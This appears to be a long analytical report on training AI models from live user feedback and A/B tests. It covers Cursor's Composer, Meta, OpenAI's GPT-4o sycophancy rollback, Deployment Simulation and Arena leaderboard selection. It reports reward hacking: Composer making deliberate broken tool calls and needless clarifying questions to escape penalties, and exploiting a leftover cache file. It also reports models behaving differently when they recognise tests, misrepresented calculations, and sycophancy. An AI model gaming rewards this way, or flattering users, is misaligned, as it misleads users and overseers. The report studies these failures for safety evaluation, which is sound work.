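| Users who send a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% | Users overlook more mistakes |
| Latency | −10.3% | The model checks less of its work |

These gains are modest. If the change is relative and 10 in 100 users sent a dissatisfied follow-up before, 9.7 would do so now. Cursor didn't publish the starting rates, the number of users or the margin of error. All three measures improved together, which is encouraging because a model that simply did less checking would normally annoy more people. But the test probably measured much the same things that the training rewarded, so it can't show whether the code was better in ways that neither captured.

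### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Jackson and colleagues also describe two cases of reward hacking. In both, Composer found an action that protected it from a negative reward.

The first involved broken tool calls. Cursor dropped any example with an invalid call from the training data, presumably because such examples looked like noise. So Composer learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail.

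Suppose that the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and Composer has a 20 percent chance of completing a task. An honest attempt averages −0.6, while a broken call gets no reward or penalty because the example disappears from the training data. Training therefore makes honest attempts at such tasks less likely but doesn't discourage broken calls, so broken calls take up a growing share of what the model does. Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but this process doesn't require intention. Tab learns to stay silent for the same reason, though Cursor wanted that behavior and never meant to give Composer a way to avoid the penalty for failure.

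Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as negative examples. That works well when a broken call ruins the task, but in a long session, one invalid call among hundreds hardly changes the final reward. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more precise correction, which the company added to that model's simulated training. Cursor inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point of the mistake and measures how it changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to produce those probabilities without the hint.

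The second hack, asking unnecessary clarifying questions, was harder to recognise because Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask a question when an edit looked risky. The reward continued to favour asking even when the request was clear, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply.

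Cursor didn't publish the faulty formula, but a simple invented one has the same effect. Suppose an edit scores 0 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, while a question always scores 0. An edit with a 95 percent chance of being kept then scores −0.05 on average, so the model gets its best score by asking questions and never editing.

Cursor noticed the falling edit rate through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised, but didn't say how it changed the reward. In the invented example, a penalty of 0.1 for each question would be enough, because Composer would then score higher on average by editing whenever it was more than 90 percent likely to be right. Choosing that number means deciding how often an assistant should interrupt people. Robinson (2026) says in *Recursive Model Improvement*, a talk about Cursor's training, that users want different balances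 between an agent that asks and one that trusts their instructions.

The share of edits that survive in an A/B test also needs to be read alongside the number of edits, because a model that replaces its riskiest edits with questions will have a larger share survive. Tab's acceptance rate similarly rose when it made fewer suggestions.

### Do real users stop the cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every step from data collection to the reward formula can contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and will object, whereas in a simulation a model that cheats gets a higher score. Each attempted hack then becomes a bug report that Cursor can use to improve the training.

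Live training removes a kind of cheating that depends on the task being artificial. Cursor creates some training tasks by deleting a feature from a working program and asking the model to rebuild it. Composer 2.5 once found the deleted function's signature in a leftover cache file. That defeats the purpose of the exercise, but it would help a programmer who had lost the function by accident. Cassano also said that models can sometimes tell when they are in a simulated environment and use tricks there that they don't use in production. When a model trains on real sessions, there is no such difference between training and production.

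The two hacks give the argument less support. Users whose tasks ended in a broken tool call could presumably see that the work wasn't done, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so their annoyance didn't affect the reward. Users could also see the unnecessary questions, but the reward still favoured asking, and Cursor caught the problem through monitoring. Monitoring also caught the cache trick in simulated training, so cheating can be exposed without live use.

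Jackson and colleagues say that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. This is true, but it doesn't address reward hacking, which happens when the reward fails to capture what users want.

Users also can't object to problems they don't notice. A programmer might ask the agent to stop a payment program from crashing. The agent could find and fix the cause, or it could make the program ignore the error and carry on, which is quicker. Ignoring the error would stop the crash, the programmer would keep the edit, and all three measures in Cursor's table would improve. If someone discovered weeks later that payments were missing, training would already have rewarded the edit, because Composer normally gets its feedback within an hour.

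How well users protect against cheating therefore depends on how carefully they check. An experienced engineer who reads every line may reject the payment fix at once, while a beginner who can't read the code will judge it by whether the crash has stopped. If both reactions count equally toward the reward and most people don't check, the model will mainly learn to produce code that looks finished. A company could reduce this risk by having experts review a random sample of accepted edits, or by waiting longer before it counts an edit as a success. Training needs fresh data, so expert review seems better than waiting. Cursor already has an offline test of code quality, but such a test catches only the faults its designers thought to include.

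Longer tasks could make it easier or harder for users to check a model's work. Jackson and colleagues expect users to give less frequent but clearer feedback, because they will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. This seems right when the result is a web page that someone can try out, but a user who gets 3,000 changed lines in a banking system may check less of the work than before.

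### Other companies, and Cursor after its sale

GitHub has trained less directly on users' clicks. To train the Copilot model that suggests a programmer's next edit, it used RL with a grader it had designed to judge the quality of suggestions. A grader can score many suggestions for the same piece of code without anyone having to see the bad ones. But it can be wrong about what programmers want, and training on live use would reveal that sooner.

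The open-source project RLinf tried to reproduce Tab's training in October 2025. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), a modified editor plugin reports a rejection if the user does anything other than press Tab within ten seconds. RLinf didn't have enough users to supply the data, so an AI model scored the suggestions from 0 to 10. Training raised a small model's average from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 of a model from the same family with about 20 times as many parameters. The same AI judge provided the training and test scores, so the result shows that the training method works but not that programmers would prefer the suggestions.

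Cursor also trains on user feedback through a slower process, which Robinson describes as an "outer loop". The company sorts users' ratings and comments by the weakness they reveal, then uses them, along with A/B results, to design new evaluations and harder training tasks. This takes longer than five hours, but it lets someone check whether a complaint reveals a real fault before the model learns from it.

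SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026, according to Verdict (2026). The two companies were already training models together and had released the first in July. It was trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how developers work with agents, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*. Its successor received extra training on anonymised Cursor workflow data, and its RL used "human and synthetic reward signals", according to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). These recorded sessions can teach a model how programmers work even if an older model took part in them, so the data doesn't have to be only hours old.

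Neither these accounts nor Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* mentions real-time RL, so it is unclear whether Cursor has applied the five-hour cycle to the Grok models or still runs it for Composer, which remained available in July. On November 30 the product became Grok Build, though it still offers models from other companies, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

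The joint training also weakened CursorBench, one of the safeguards the cycle had relied on. Cursor disclosed that Grok 4.5's training had accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's own code, which gave the model an unfair advantage on the test. A test that a model has partly seen is a poor check on whether an update has made the model worse. Cursor removed the data for later models and began a larger revision of the test.

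Longer tasks may force Cursor to update the model less often. For Grok 4.7, Cursor weighted the RL toward problems that take many hours. If an agent works on a task for six hours and Cursor replaces the model every five, Cursor will have replaced the model before the user can judge the result. Cassano said Cursor was still shortening the update cycle to make training more stable, but would have to lengthen it again as tasks got longer.

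## How live A/B tests choose between model versions

Cursor replaced its model every five hours, too often to run a two-week A/B test on each version. OpenAI's larger updates come weeks or months apart, so it has time to test a candidate on a small share of users first.

An A/B test runs both versions during the same weeks, so changes in users and their requests affect both groups equally. These changes happen all the time, and they can distort a comparison of the month before a release with the month after. If a new model came out as schools closed for the summer, for example, such a comparison would mix the effects of the holidays with those of the model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that the rates typically varied more during the life of one model than between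 that model and the next. Edits to the system prompt may explain part of this variation, and so may the time of year.

### Setting up a test

Suppose a company has a current model and one candidate. Its software converts each account number into a random-looking number from 0 to 99. Accounts with a 0 get the candidate, accounts with a 1 form the comparison group, and the rest stay out of the test. Each person keeps the same version throughout. If the software chose a model separately for each message, one conversation could contain answers from both, and no one could tell which model had brought the user back the next day.

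The company also picks a primary metric, which the candidate is supposed to improve, such as the share of users who return in their second week. Guardrail metrics, such as waiting time, cost or safety flags, must not get much worse. A test should cover whole weeks, because people ask different things on different days, and it should last long enough for curiosity about a new style to wear off.

A company might decide to release the candidate if retention rises significantly and no guardrail metric gets worse by more than 1 percent. "Significantly" usually means that if the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a difference this large less than 5 percent of the time. The company should set the rule and the end date in advance. If it checks the results at ten evenly spaced points and stops as soon as one looks significant, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5 percent to about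 19 percent.

The number of users a test needs depends on the smallest difference the team wants to detect. If 30 percent of users normally return, a test needs about 33,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 31 percent. To have the same chance of detecting a rise to 30.2 percent, it needs more than 800,000 in each group.

The choice of metrics matters more than this arithmetic, because a test can't detect a harmful change that none of its metrics measure. In April 2025, OpenAI trusted a favourable result even though its tests had no good measure of sycophancy.

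### Choosing a winner is also optimisation

A company could keep a promise never to train on user data and still end up with a model shaped by users' clicks, by training several versions, testing them and keeping the one that users liked best.

Some of the winner's lead will be luck. Suppose five candidates would each get a thumbs-up on 70 percent of rated answers, and the test measures this rate with a standard error of half a percentage point. Noise alone will put the best of the five results about 1.16 standard errors too high on average, at about 70.6 percent. After release, the winner's rate will drop back to 70 percent, and the company may wrongly conclude that users have tired of it. Testing the winner again on new users gives an unbiased estimate.

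Luck doesn't change the model's behaviour, but real differences between the candidates do. If their true scores have a standard deviation of s and the measurement error is e, then:

winner's average measured lead = 1.16 × √(s² + e²)

winner's average true lead = 1.16 × s² / √(s² + e²)

When s and e are both 1, the winner appears to lead by 1.64 and really leads by 0.82.

The choice also affects any trait that tends to go with a high score. Suppose flattery has a correlation of 0.3 with the true score. Each round raises flattery by 0.3 × 0.82, or about 0.25 standard deviations. After ten rounds the model is 2.5 standard deviations more flattering, provided that each round's candidates vary as much as the first round's. This happens even though nobody rewarded flattery in training and no single release made a noticeable difference. Farmers have long seen the same effect when they breed only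 from the cows that give the most milk, because other traits change along with the yield.

Choosing between versions with A/B tests puts much weaker pressure on a model than training on clicks. A choice among five versions adds at most log₂(5) ≈ 2.3 bits of information about users to the model, whereas a reward model can learn from millions of reactions. But engineers also learn from the tests. If versions with warmer openings win three times in a row, the team will probably propose warmer candidates for the fourth test, and the model will change faster than the formula predicts.

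If the metric captures what helps people, repeated selection through A/B tests improves the product and removes slow or broken versions. If it doesn't, selection can favor versions that score well without helping people. Any reward signal carries this risk, but it is easier to overlook in an A/B test because the test looks like a measurement rather than part of the training.

### How strong was Meta's result?

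Meta's test of models trained on users' heart reactions is one of the few whose results outsiders can recalculate. Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to the baseline, the moderate version or the aggressive version, and each version answered at least a million prompts. In their calculation, the baseline received hearts on 0.1 percent of its replies, or 1,000 per million. The moderate version received 9.7 percent more hearts, or 1,097 per million.

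The test statistic z is the difference divided by its standard error:

z = (0.001097 − 0.001) / √(2 × 0.0010485 × 0.9989515 / 1,000,000) ≈ 2.12

Here 0.0010485 is the average of the two rates. A z of 2.12 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.034, just below the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

This treats every prompt as an independent piece of evidence, although Meta assigned users and not prompts. Some people send hearts often and most never do, so ten prompts from one person reveal less than ten prompts from ten people. The usual correction multiplies the variance by:

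1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In this formula, m is the number of prompts per user and ρ is the correlation between reactions from the same user. Han and colleagues published neither, but modest values are enough to change the conclusion. With 10 prompts per user and a correlation of 0.05, the variance is 1.45 times as large, and z falls to 2.12 / √1.45, or about 1.76. Heavy users increase the variance further, so the third row of the table assumes the same average but very uneven use, with a standard deviation of 10 prompts.

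| Assumption | Moderate version: z | Moderate version: p | Aggressive version: z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt independent | 2.12 | 0.034 | 5.9 |
| 10 prompts per user, correlation 0.05 | 1.76 | 0.08 | 4.9 |
| Average of 10, very uneven use | 1.52 | 0.13 | 4.2 |

The aggressive version's 28 percent gain holds under all three assumptions. The moderate version probably earned more hearts too, since it had the same training with a third of the weight on hearts, but the size of its gain is very uncertain: under the second assumption, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 1 percent fall to a 21 percent rise. Because Meta compared two candidates with the baseline, a common correction would lower the significance threshold for each from 0.05 to 0.025. The moderate version missed that threshold even in Meta's own calculation. Meta's researchers preferred the moderate version, although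 the evidence for its gain was weaker.

A company can avoid the problem by calculating one heart rate for each user and comparing the averages of those rates. The company has the data to do this, and the calculation costs nothing.

### Harms that a test misses

Meta had about a thousand hearts per group to count. Serious harms are often rarer than that, and they are harder to recognise.

Suppose that 0.07 percent of users have a serious problem connected with the assistant in a given period, such as a delusion that its answers reinforce, and that a new model raises that share by a fifth. In a test with 100,000 users per group, about 70 people would have the problem with the old model and 84 with the new one. The z-score for this difference is 14 / √(70 + 84), or about 1.1, which is well within the range of chance. A test of this size would miss the increase about four times out of five. Among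 900 million users, the same increase would affect another 126,000 people.

The number of users needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rare harm is roughly:

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

If p₁ is 0.0007 and p₂ is 0.00084, n is a little over 600,000. A test that large would cause more than 80 additional cases.

Even this assumes that the company can identify every case correctly. If it instead used a classifier that caught 80 percent of real cases and wrongly flagged one in a thousand other users, the smaller test would flag about 156 people in one group and 167 in the other, most of them wrongly. The number of users needed per group would rise to about 2 million. Without a classifier, the test couldn't detect the difference however many users it included.

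Many guardrails also put the burden of proof on the wrong side, because they block a release only if the test finds a significant rise in harm. Such a rule is easiest to pass with a small test, which rarely finds anything significant. The result of 70 cases against 84 is compatible with anything from a fall of about 15 percent to a rise of about 55 percent. A stricter rule would require the test to rule out a rise above some limit, such as 20 percent. It would block this candidate and many harmless ones, so a company using it would need larger tests or better ways to look for harm.

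Two-week tests can also miss slow effects. Someone might gradually stop calling friends over six months because the assistant is always available, yet look like a satisfied user for the first two weeks. A company could keep a small group on the old model for half a year. That takes computing capacity, and the company may have replaced the new model several times by the end. But the comparison could still show whether the whole series of updates had been good for people, which a chain of two-week tests can't.

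A model's replies can also affect people other than the user. A user who describes a quarrel with his sister may be delighted with a reply that takes his side, but the test doesn't collect his sister's opinion of it. A programmer may keep code that a colleague later has to repair. If that colleague is in the comparison group, the candidate's bad code makes the old model's users less productive too, which shrinks the measured difference. Teams can address this by assigning whole offices or schools to one version and measuring everyone in them, but a test that had 100,000 independent users may then have only a few hundred independent groups.

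### Predicting the result before users see the model

Live tests are slow and expose people to unproven models, so companies look for offline measures that predict the results. Meta used P[Love], the reward model it had trained to predict hearts. Han and colleagues had ten earlier models answer the same 10,000 prompts, averaged each model's P[Love] scores, and found a correlation of 0.95 between those averages and the change in hearts in past A/B tests. They concluded that Meta could use the score to block any release that would reduce hearts, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

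Ten models is a small sample, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. Han and colleagues also removed the numbers from their chart, so readers can't see how large the prediction errors were.

A bigger limitation is that Meta had not optimised any of the ten models for hearts. For such models, a high score probably means that people will like the answers. Once a team trains a model on P[Love], a high score may also mean that the model has learned to do something that P[Love] scores too highly, such as saying goodbye. The score correctly predicted that the aggressive version would get more hearts than the moderate one, but it couldn't show that some of those hearts came from behaviour that cut conversations short.

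Using the score only to choose between models also makes it less reliable, though more slowly. A company might have enough live traffic to test five candidates, but it can screen a hundred with an offline score. The best of a hundred equally good candidates scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average by luck, compared with 1.16 for the best of five. A predictor that makes it easy to screen many candidates therefore increases both the selection pressure on the model and the risk of choosing one because the predictor overrated it.

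### Forecasting misbehaviour at OpenAI

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, described in the first section, replays recent ChatGPT conversations to predict how often a model will misbehave rather than how much people will like it. The candidate and the old model respond to the same conversations, so differences between users largely cancel out.

A GPT-5 Thinking model grades the simulated replies for each kind of misbehaviour. After the release, it grades real replies with the same instructions, and the researchers compare the rates of misbehaviour in the two sets. This tests the forecast fairly, but the forecast would still look accurate if the grader missed half of the deceptive answers in each.

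Williams and colleagues compared the method with two alternatives. The first, Challenging Prompts, is OpenAI's existing set of prompts that made earlier models misbehave. It covers only disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material. The second assumes that each rate is unchanged from the previous model.

| Comparison | Deployment Simulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Correct direction of change, all 27 cases of disallowed content | 20 | Challenging Prompts: 16 |
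| Correct direction, the 13 cases that changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 | Challenging Prompts: 7 |
| Closer estimate for GPT-5.4, 9 kinds of disallowed content | 6 | Challenging Prompts: 3 |
| Closer estimate for GPT-5.4, all 20 kinds of misbehaviour | 11 | No change: 9 |
| Closer estimate, the 11 kinds that changed by at least 1.5 times | 8 | No change: 3 |

The 12 out of 13 is impressive, but a company can't know which 13 cases belong in that row until after the release. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six mistakes in that row concerned extremism. Every model passed all the extremism prompts, so there was no change to extrapolate from.

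Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation did not beat the assumption of no change (p = 0.66). GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many respects, and that assumption is hard to beat where little changes. The simulation is more useful for warning of large changes than for making precise estimates.

The researchers registered their first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 Thinking came out, and those forecasts did not significantly beat either alternative. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. Later they corrected two errors that had made the method look better than it was. After the corrections, the method's advantage over Challenging Prompts was barely significant (p = 0.047), and the researchers say this should not count as confirmation.

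The largest error concerned calculator hacking, OpenAI's name for GPT-5.1 presenting calculations as web searches. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so that any remaining difference from real use had to come from the simulation itself. This difference explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of ChatGPT's software, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team says it has since fixed what it thinks was the main fault, which was that the simulation used a different system for generating replies.

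Tools are harder to simulate, because a coding agent may change files or send requests that no one can safely repeat. The researchers therefore had a second model simulate the tools. At first, a model that compared real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original session, the code as it was at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The experiment used the work of OpenAI employees, so it provides little evidence about customers with unfamiliar tools.

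Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to behave well only because it recognises a test. When asked to identify evaluations, GPT-5.2 flagged at least 98.9 percent of sessions from traditional tests. It also flagged 5.4 percent of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1 percent of simulated ones.

Outsiders can try a rougher version of this method with WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations. Its estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. In 64 percent of comparisons, it correctly predicted which of two models would behave better. That is useful for a regulator or a university with no access to private chats, but far from enough to approve a release.

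OpenAI's own data also has gaps. The ChatGPT studies left out business accounts, API customers, Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files and everyone who had opted out of training. They would miss, for example, a failure that occurs mainly when people upload medical records. The simulation also stops after one reply, so it would miss a harm that develops over many conversations.

### Public rankings as another selection pressure

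Companies also choose between versions with a test that they don't run themselves. On Arena, the public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LM Arena, visitors choose between answers from two unnamed models. Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between two scores:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

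A model that leads another by 100 points should win 64 percent of the time, and one that leads by 13 points should win 52 percent of the time. Small leads can still decide a model's rank. In October 2026, second and tenth place in the text ranking were 13 points apart, according to IT之家's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026).

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies privately tested many versions of their models on Chatbot Arena and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025. To show how much scores could differ by chance, the researchers, several of whom worked for the AI company Cohere, secretly submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

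Arena replied that the two results were within the margin of error. That is correct, but it supports the researchers' argument, because a company that is allowed to discard the lower score can gain a better rank from random error alone. Arena also calculated that picking the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes each would add only about 11 points, and that the advantage would fade as new votes arrived. That figure is plausible, because the error margins that IT之家 lists imply a standard error of about 6 points after 3,000 votes, and the best of 50 equal versions should score about 2.25 standard errors, or 13 points, above average. An advantage of that size could be worth several places among today's top ten.

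New votes remove the effect of luck, but any real difference in what voters like remains. If version 19 wins because it is more cheerful and uses more emojis, it will probably keep winning. Arena's operators said it was a positive thing if testing "helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences", according to The Decoder. Whether this is positive depends on how well a quick choice between two answers reflects how useful they are to someone who has to rely on one of them.

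Llama 4 showed how far the two can diverge. Meta entered an experimental version of its Maverick model, which ranked near the top of the site's leaderboard. The standard version that developers could download ranked 32nd, The Decoder (2025) reported. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He also said he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models for years, so he was not speaking as someone who ran the tests.

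Companies can also train on the data they collect from Arena. Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data and raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Other tests showed little benefit. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. The result still suggests that a model can get much better at one kind of comparison without getting better in general.

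### What has changed at Arena since 2025

Arena has closed the loophole that Meta used. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, require a company that wants a score for a model just before its public release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena removes the score if the released model differs. It also labels the score of any model tested anonymously as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release, which removes most of the effect of luck on the score.

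Companies may still test several unreleased versions on Arena and withdraw them, and Arena gives them conversation data to help them improve their models. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and limit how many versions a company could test at once, for example to three. Arena also has a commercial reason to help the companies it ranks, since it sells them detailed analyses of its users' votes. Its annualized revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

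Arena has also had to correct its measurements for biases that could occur in any company's own A/B tests. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported that people voting during ordinary chats favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now estimates both effects and subtracts them.

In June, Arena added a ranking of agents based on votes and on user actions, such as downloading a file or asking for another attempt. One of the ranking's measures, steerability, at first recorded only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user's correction. Models that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to score, and a model that made none earned nothing. In September, Arena changed the formula to count every turn it could judge. In October, it added an Alignment Index, which tracks unauthorised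 actions, false attributions and false claims to have finished a task. Developers now have a reason to select for honesty as well as appeal, at least for the kinds of dishonesty that Arena can detect.

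## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that had won its A/B test, although some of its testers thought something was wrong with the model. OpenAI withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. This is the best-documented conflict between product metrics and expert judgement at an AI company, because there are two accounts of it.

OpenAI's own account consists of *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement from the week of the rollback, and the longer post of May 2 described in the first section. The other account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The accounts agree on the main events but differ on how clear the warning was and on the quality of the model OpenAI went back to.

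### OpenAI's account

OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, improvements to memory, and fresher training data. The feedback change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was a sensible addition, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but combining them could still produce a bad result. Suppose honest answers normally earn 0.10 more reward than flattering ones, and each of three changes reduces this lead by 0.04. Any one change leaves honest answers ahead by 0.06, but all three together put flattering answers ahead by 0.02.

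OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined model looked fine, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's subjective impressions. It launched the model, and a week later described the decision as "the wrong call".

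### The version called HH

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe what happened inside the teams during the same weeks. Nick Turley, who had worked on consumer apps before joining OpenAI, ran ChatGPT and oversaw the update. In early 2023 he had hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used the product, which was controversial among researchers who didn't see why that mattered. By April 2025 the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure.

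Engineers made many versions of the new GPT-4o, each from a slightly different recipe, and tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores on users. A version known internally as HH was the clear winner. The Times, citing four employees, reported that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's post is less specific, listing "usage patterns" among the things an A/B test measures.

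HH then went to the Model Behavior team for a "vibe check". A member of the team told the Times that HH had seemed off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and agreed with users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

This makes the warning sound more specific than it does in OpenAI's post, which says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. Both accounts may be true if testers weren't required to check for sycophancy but some noticed it anyway. But if the Slack channel existed before the launch, the people who made the decision could have learned what the testers were worried about.

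### Why no check stopped the launch

| Check | What it measured | Result | Why it didn't stop the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good | No launch test tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly help for malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Among the best candidates, according to the Times | Flattery was not a blocking offence |
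| Vibe checks | How the model felt to experienced testers | "Slightly off" | OpenAI gave the impressions less weight than the numbers |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage | Users preferred HH | Flattery can improve all of these |

The lack of a sycophancy test before launch is the hardest part to excuse. OpenAI's Model Spec already told the model not to be sycophantic, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that a researcher had described the danger in 2021 and that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI was working on such tests but had not made them part of its launch process. Even a bad score might not have stopped the update, because most of OpenAI's tests of model misbehaviour could not block a release at the time.

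OpenAI also misjudged the strength of its evidence. An A/B win was equally likely whether HH was a better model or merely a more flattering one, so it couldn't help anyone decide between the two, but the testers' doubts could. Suppose someone at OpenAI had started with a 10 percent suspicion that HH was too flattering, and that experts are four times as likely to call a model "off" when it is too flattering as when it isn't. The testers' comments should then have raised that suspicion to about 31 percent. That would justify a week of further testing for a product with 500 million users, though it isn't enough to reject the model.

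### Release, patch and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Altman wrote on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality." Complaints began at once. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI said that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

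The people in the A/B test had liked the same model. One likely reason for the difference is that a test counts preferences without measuring how strong they are. If 55 percent of users mildly prefer a new version and 45 percent strongly dislike it, the new version wins. People in a small test also can't easily compare the responses they get. A user may be pleased when ChatGPT calls his idea brilliant, until he sees on social media that it is telling everyone the same thing.

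By Sunday OpenAI knew that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night, which quickly reduced the problem, and started the rollback on Monday. Engineers spread the rollback over about a day to keep the service stable.

OpenAI said that users were back on an earlier version with "more balanced" behaviour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify that version as GG, from late March, and report that it was sycophantic too. Altman had already written publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". But GG was better at maths, science and coding than the versions before it, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains, so it made GG the default again for hundreds of millions of people, with an adjusted system prompt. OpenAI later conceded in its GPT-5 system card that prompts have less effect on a model than post-training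 does.

HH was widely available for only about four days, so it can't be responsible for most of the harm people associate with GPT-4o in 2025. As early as March, Altman and other leaders had received strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The Times found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, some of which led to lawsuits, and reported that the problem lasted through the spring and summer.

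### How much the thumbs reward explains

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It believed that the combined changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably added to the sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so in general.

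In the Times's simpler account, teams met in a hurriedly arranged war room on the Monday, examined what had gone into HH and concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This fits OpenAI's account, because giving more weight to those exchanges means giving less to everything else.

Neither account reports retraining HH without the thumbs reward and measuring how sycophantic the result is. Doing this, and repeating it for memory and for the newer data, would show how much each contributed to the sycophancy and whether their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects.

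GG was already sycophantic a month before HH. OpenAI's post says that the April update "introduced" the thumbs reward, and if that reward was new in HH, it can't have caused the sycophancy in GG. In that case, something else must have pushed GPT-4o in the same direction, perhaps the side-by-side choices that OpenAI was already using in training. Choosing between candidate versions by their A/B results may also have contributed, because it favours flattering ones even when no reward does. Removing the thumbs reward would then have fixed the worst of the sycophancy but left its original source in place.

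### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

In the May 2 post, OpenAI promised to:

1. approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and let problems with it block a release;
2. add an "alpha" phase in some cases, in which volunteers try a model early;
3. give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing;
4. improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests;
5. test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec, and add sycophancy tests to the launch process;
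6. announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI soon introduced the sycophancy tests. In training GPT-5, released in August 2025, it graded the model's answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the grade as a reward. According to the GPT-5 system card, the score on OpenAI's offline test, where lower is better, fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies from the fast model were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users.

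These are large improvements, and the live figures are especially useful because they come from the kind of test that missed the problem in April. But a model trained against a grader can learn forms of flattery that the grader doesn't detect. For example, it might stop calling a business plan brilliant and instead leave out its worst flaw. OpenAI did not say whether the tests used the same grader as the training. If they did, the tests would also miss this kind of flattery.

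The evidence on sycophancy from 2026 is less direct. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has no section on it. Neither the safety section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) nor the alignment section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a separate sycophancy test. OpenAI may still run one internally, but readers can't use these sections to compare sycophancy scores across models.

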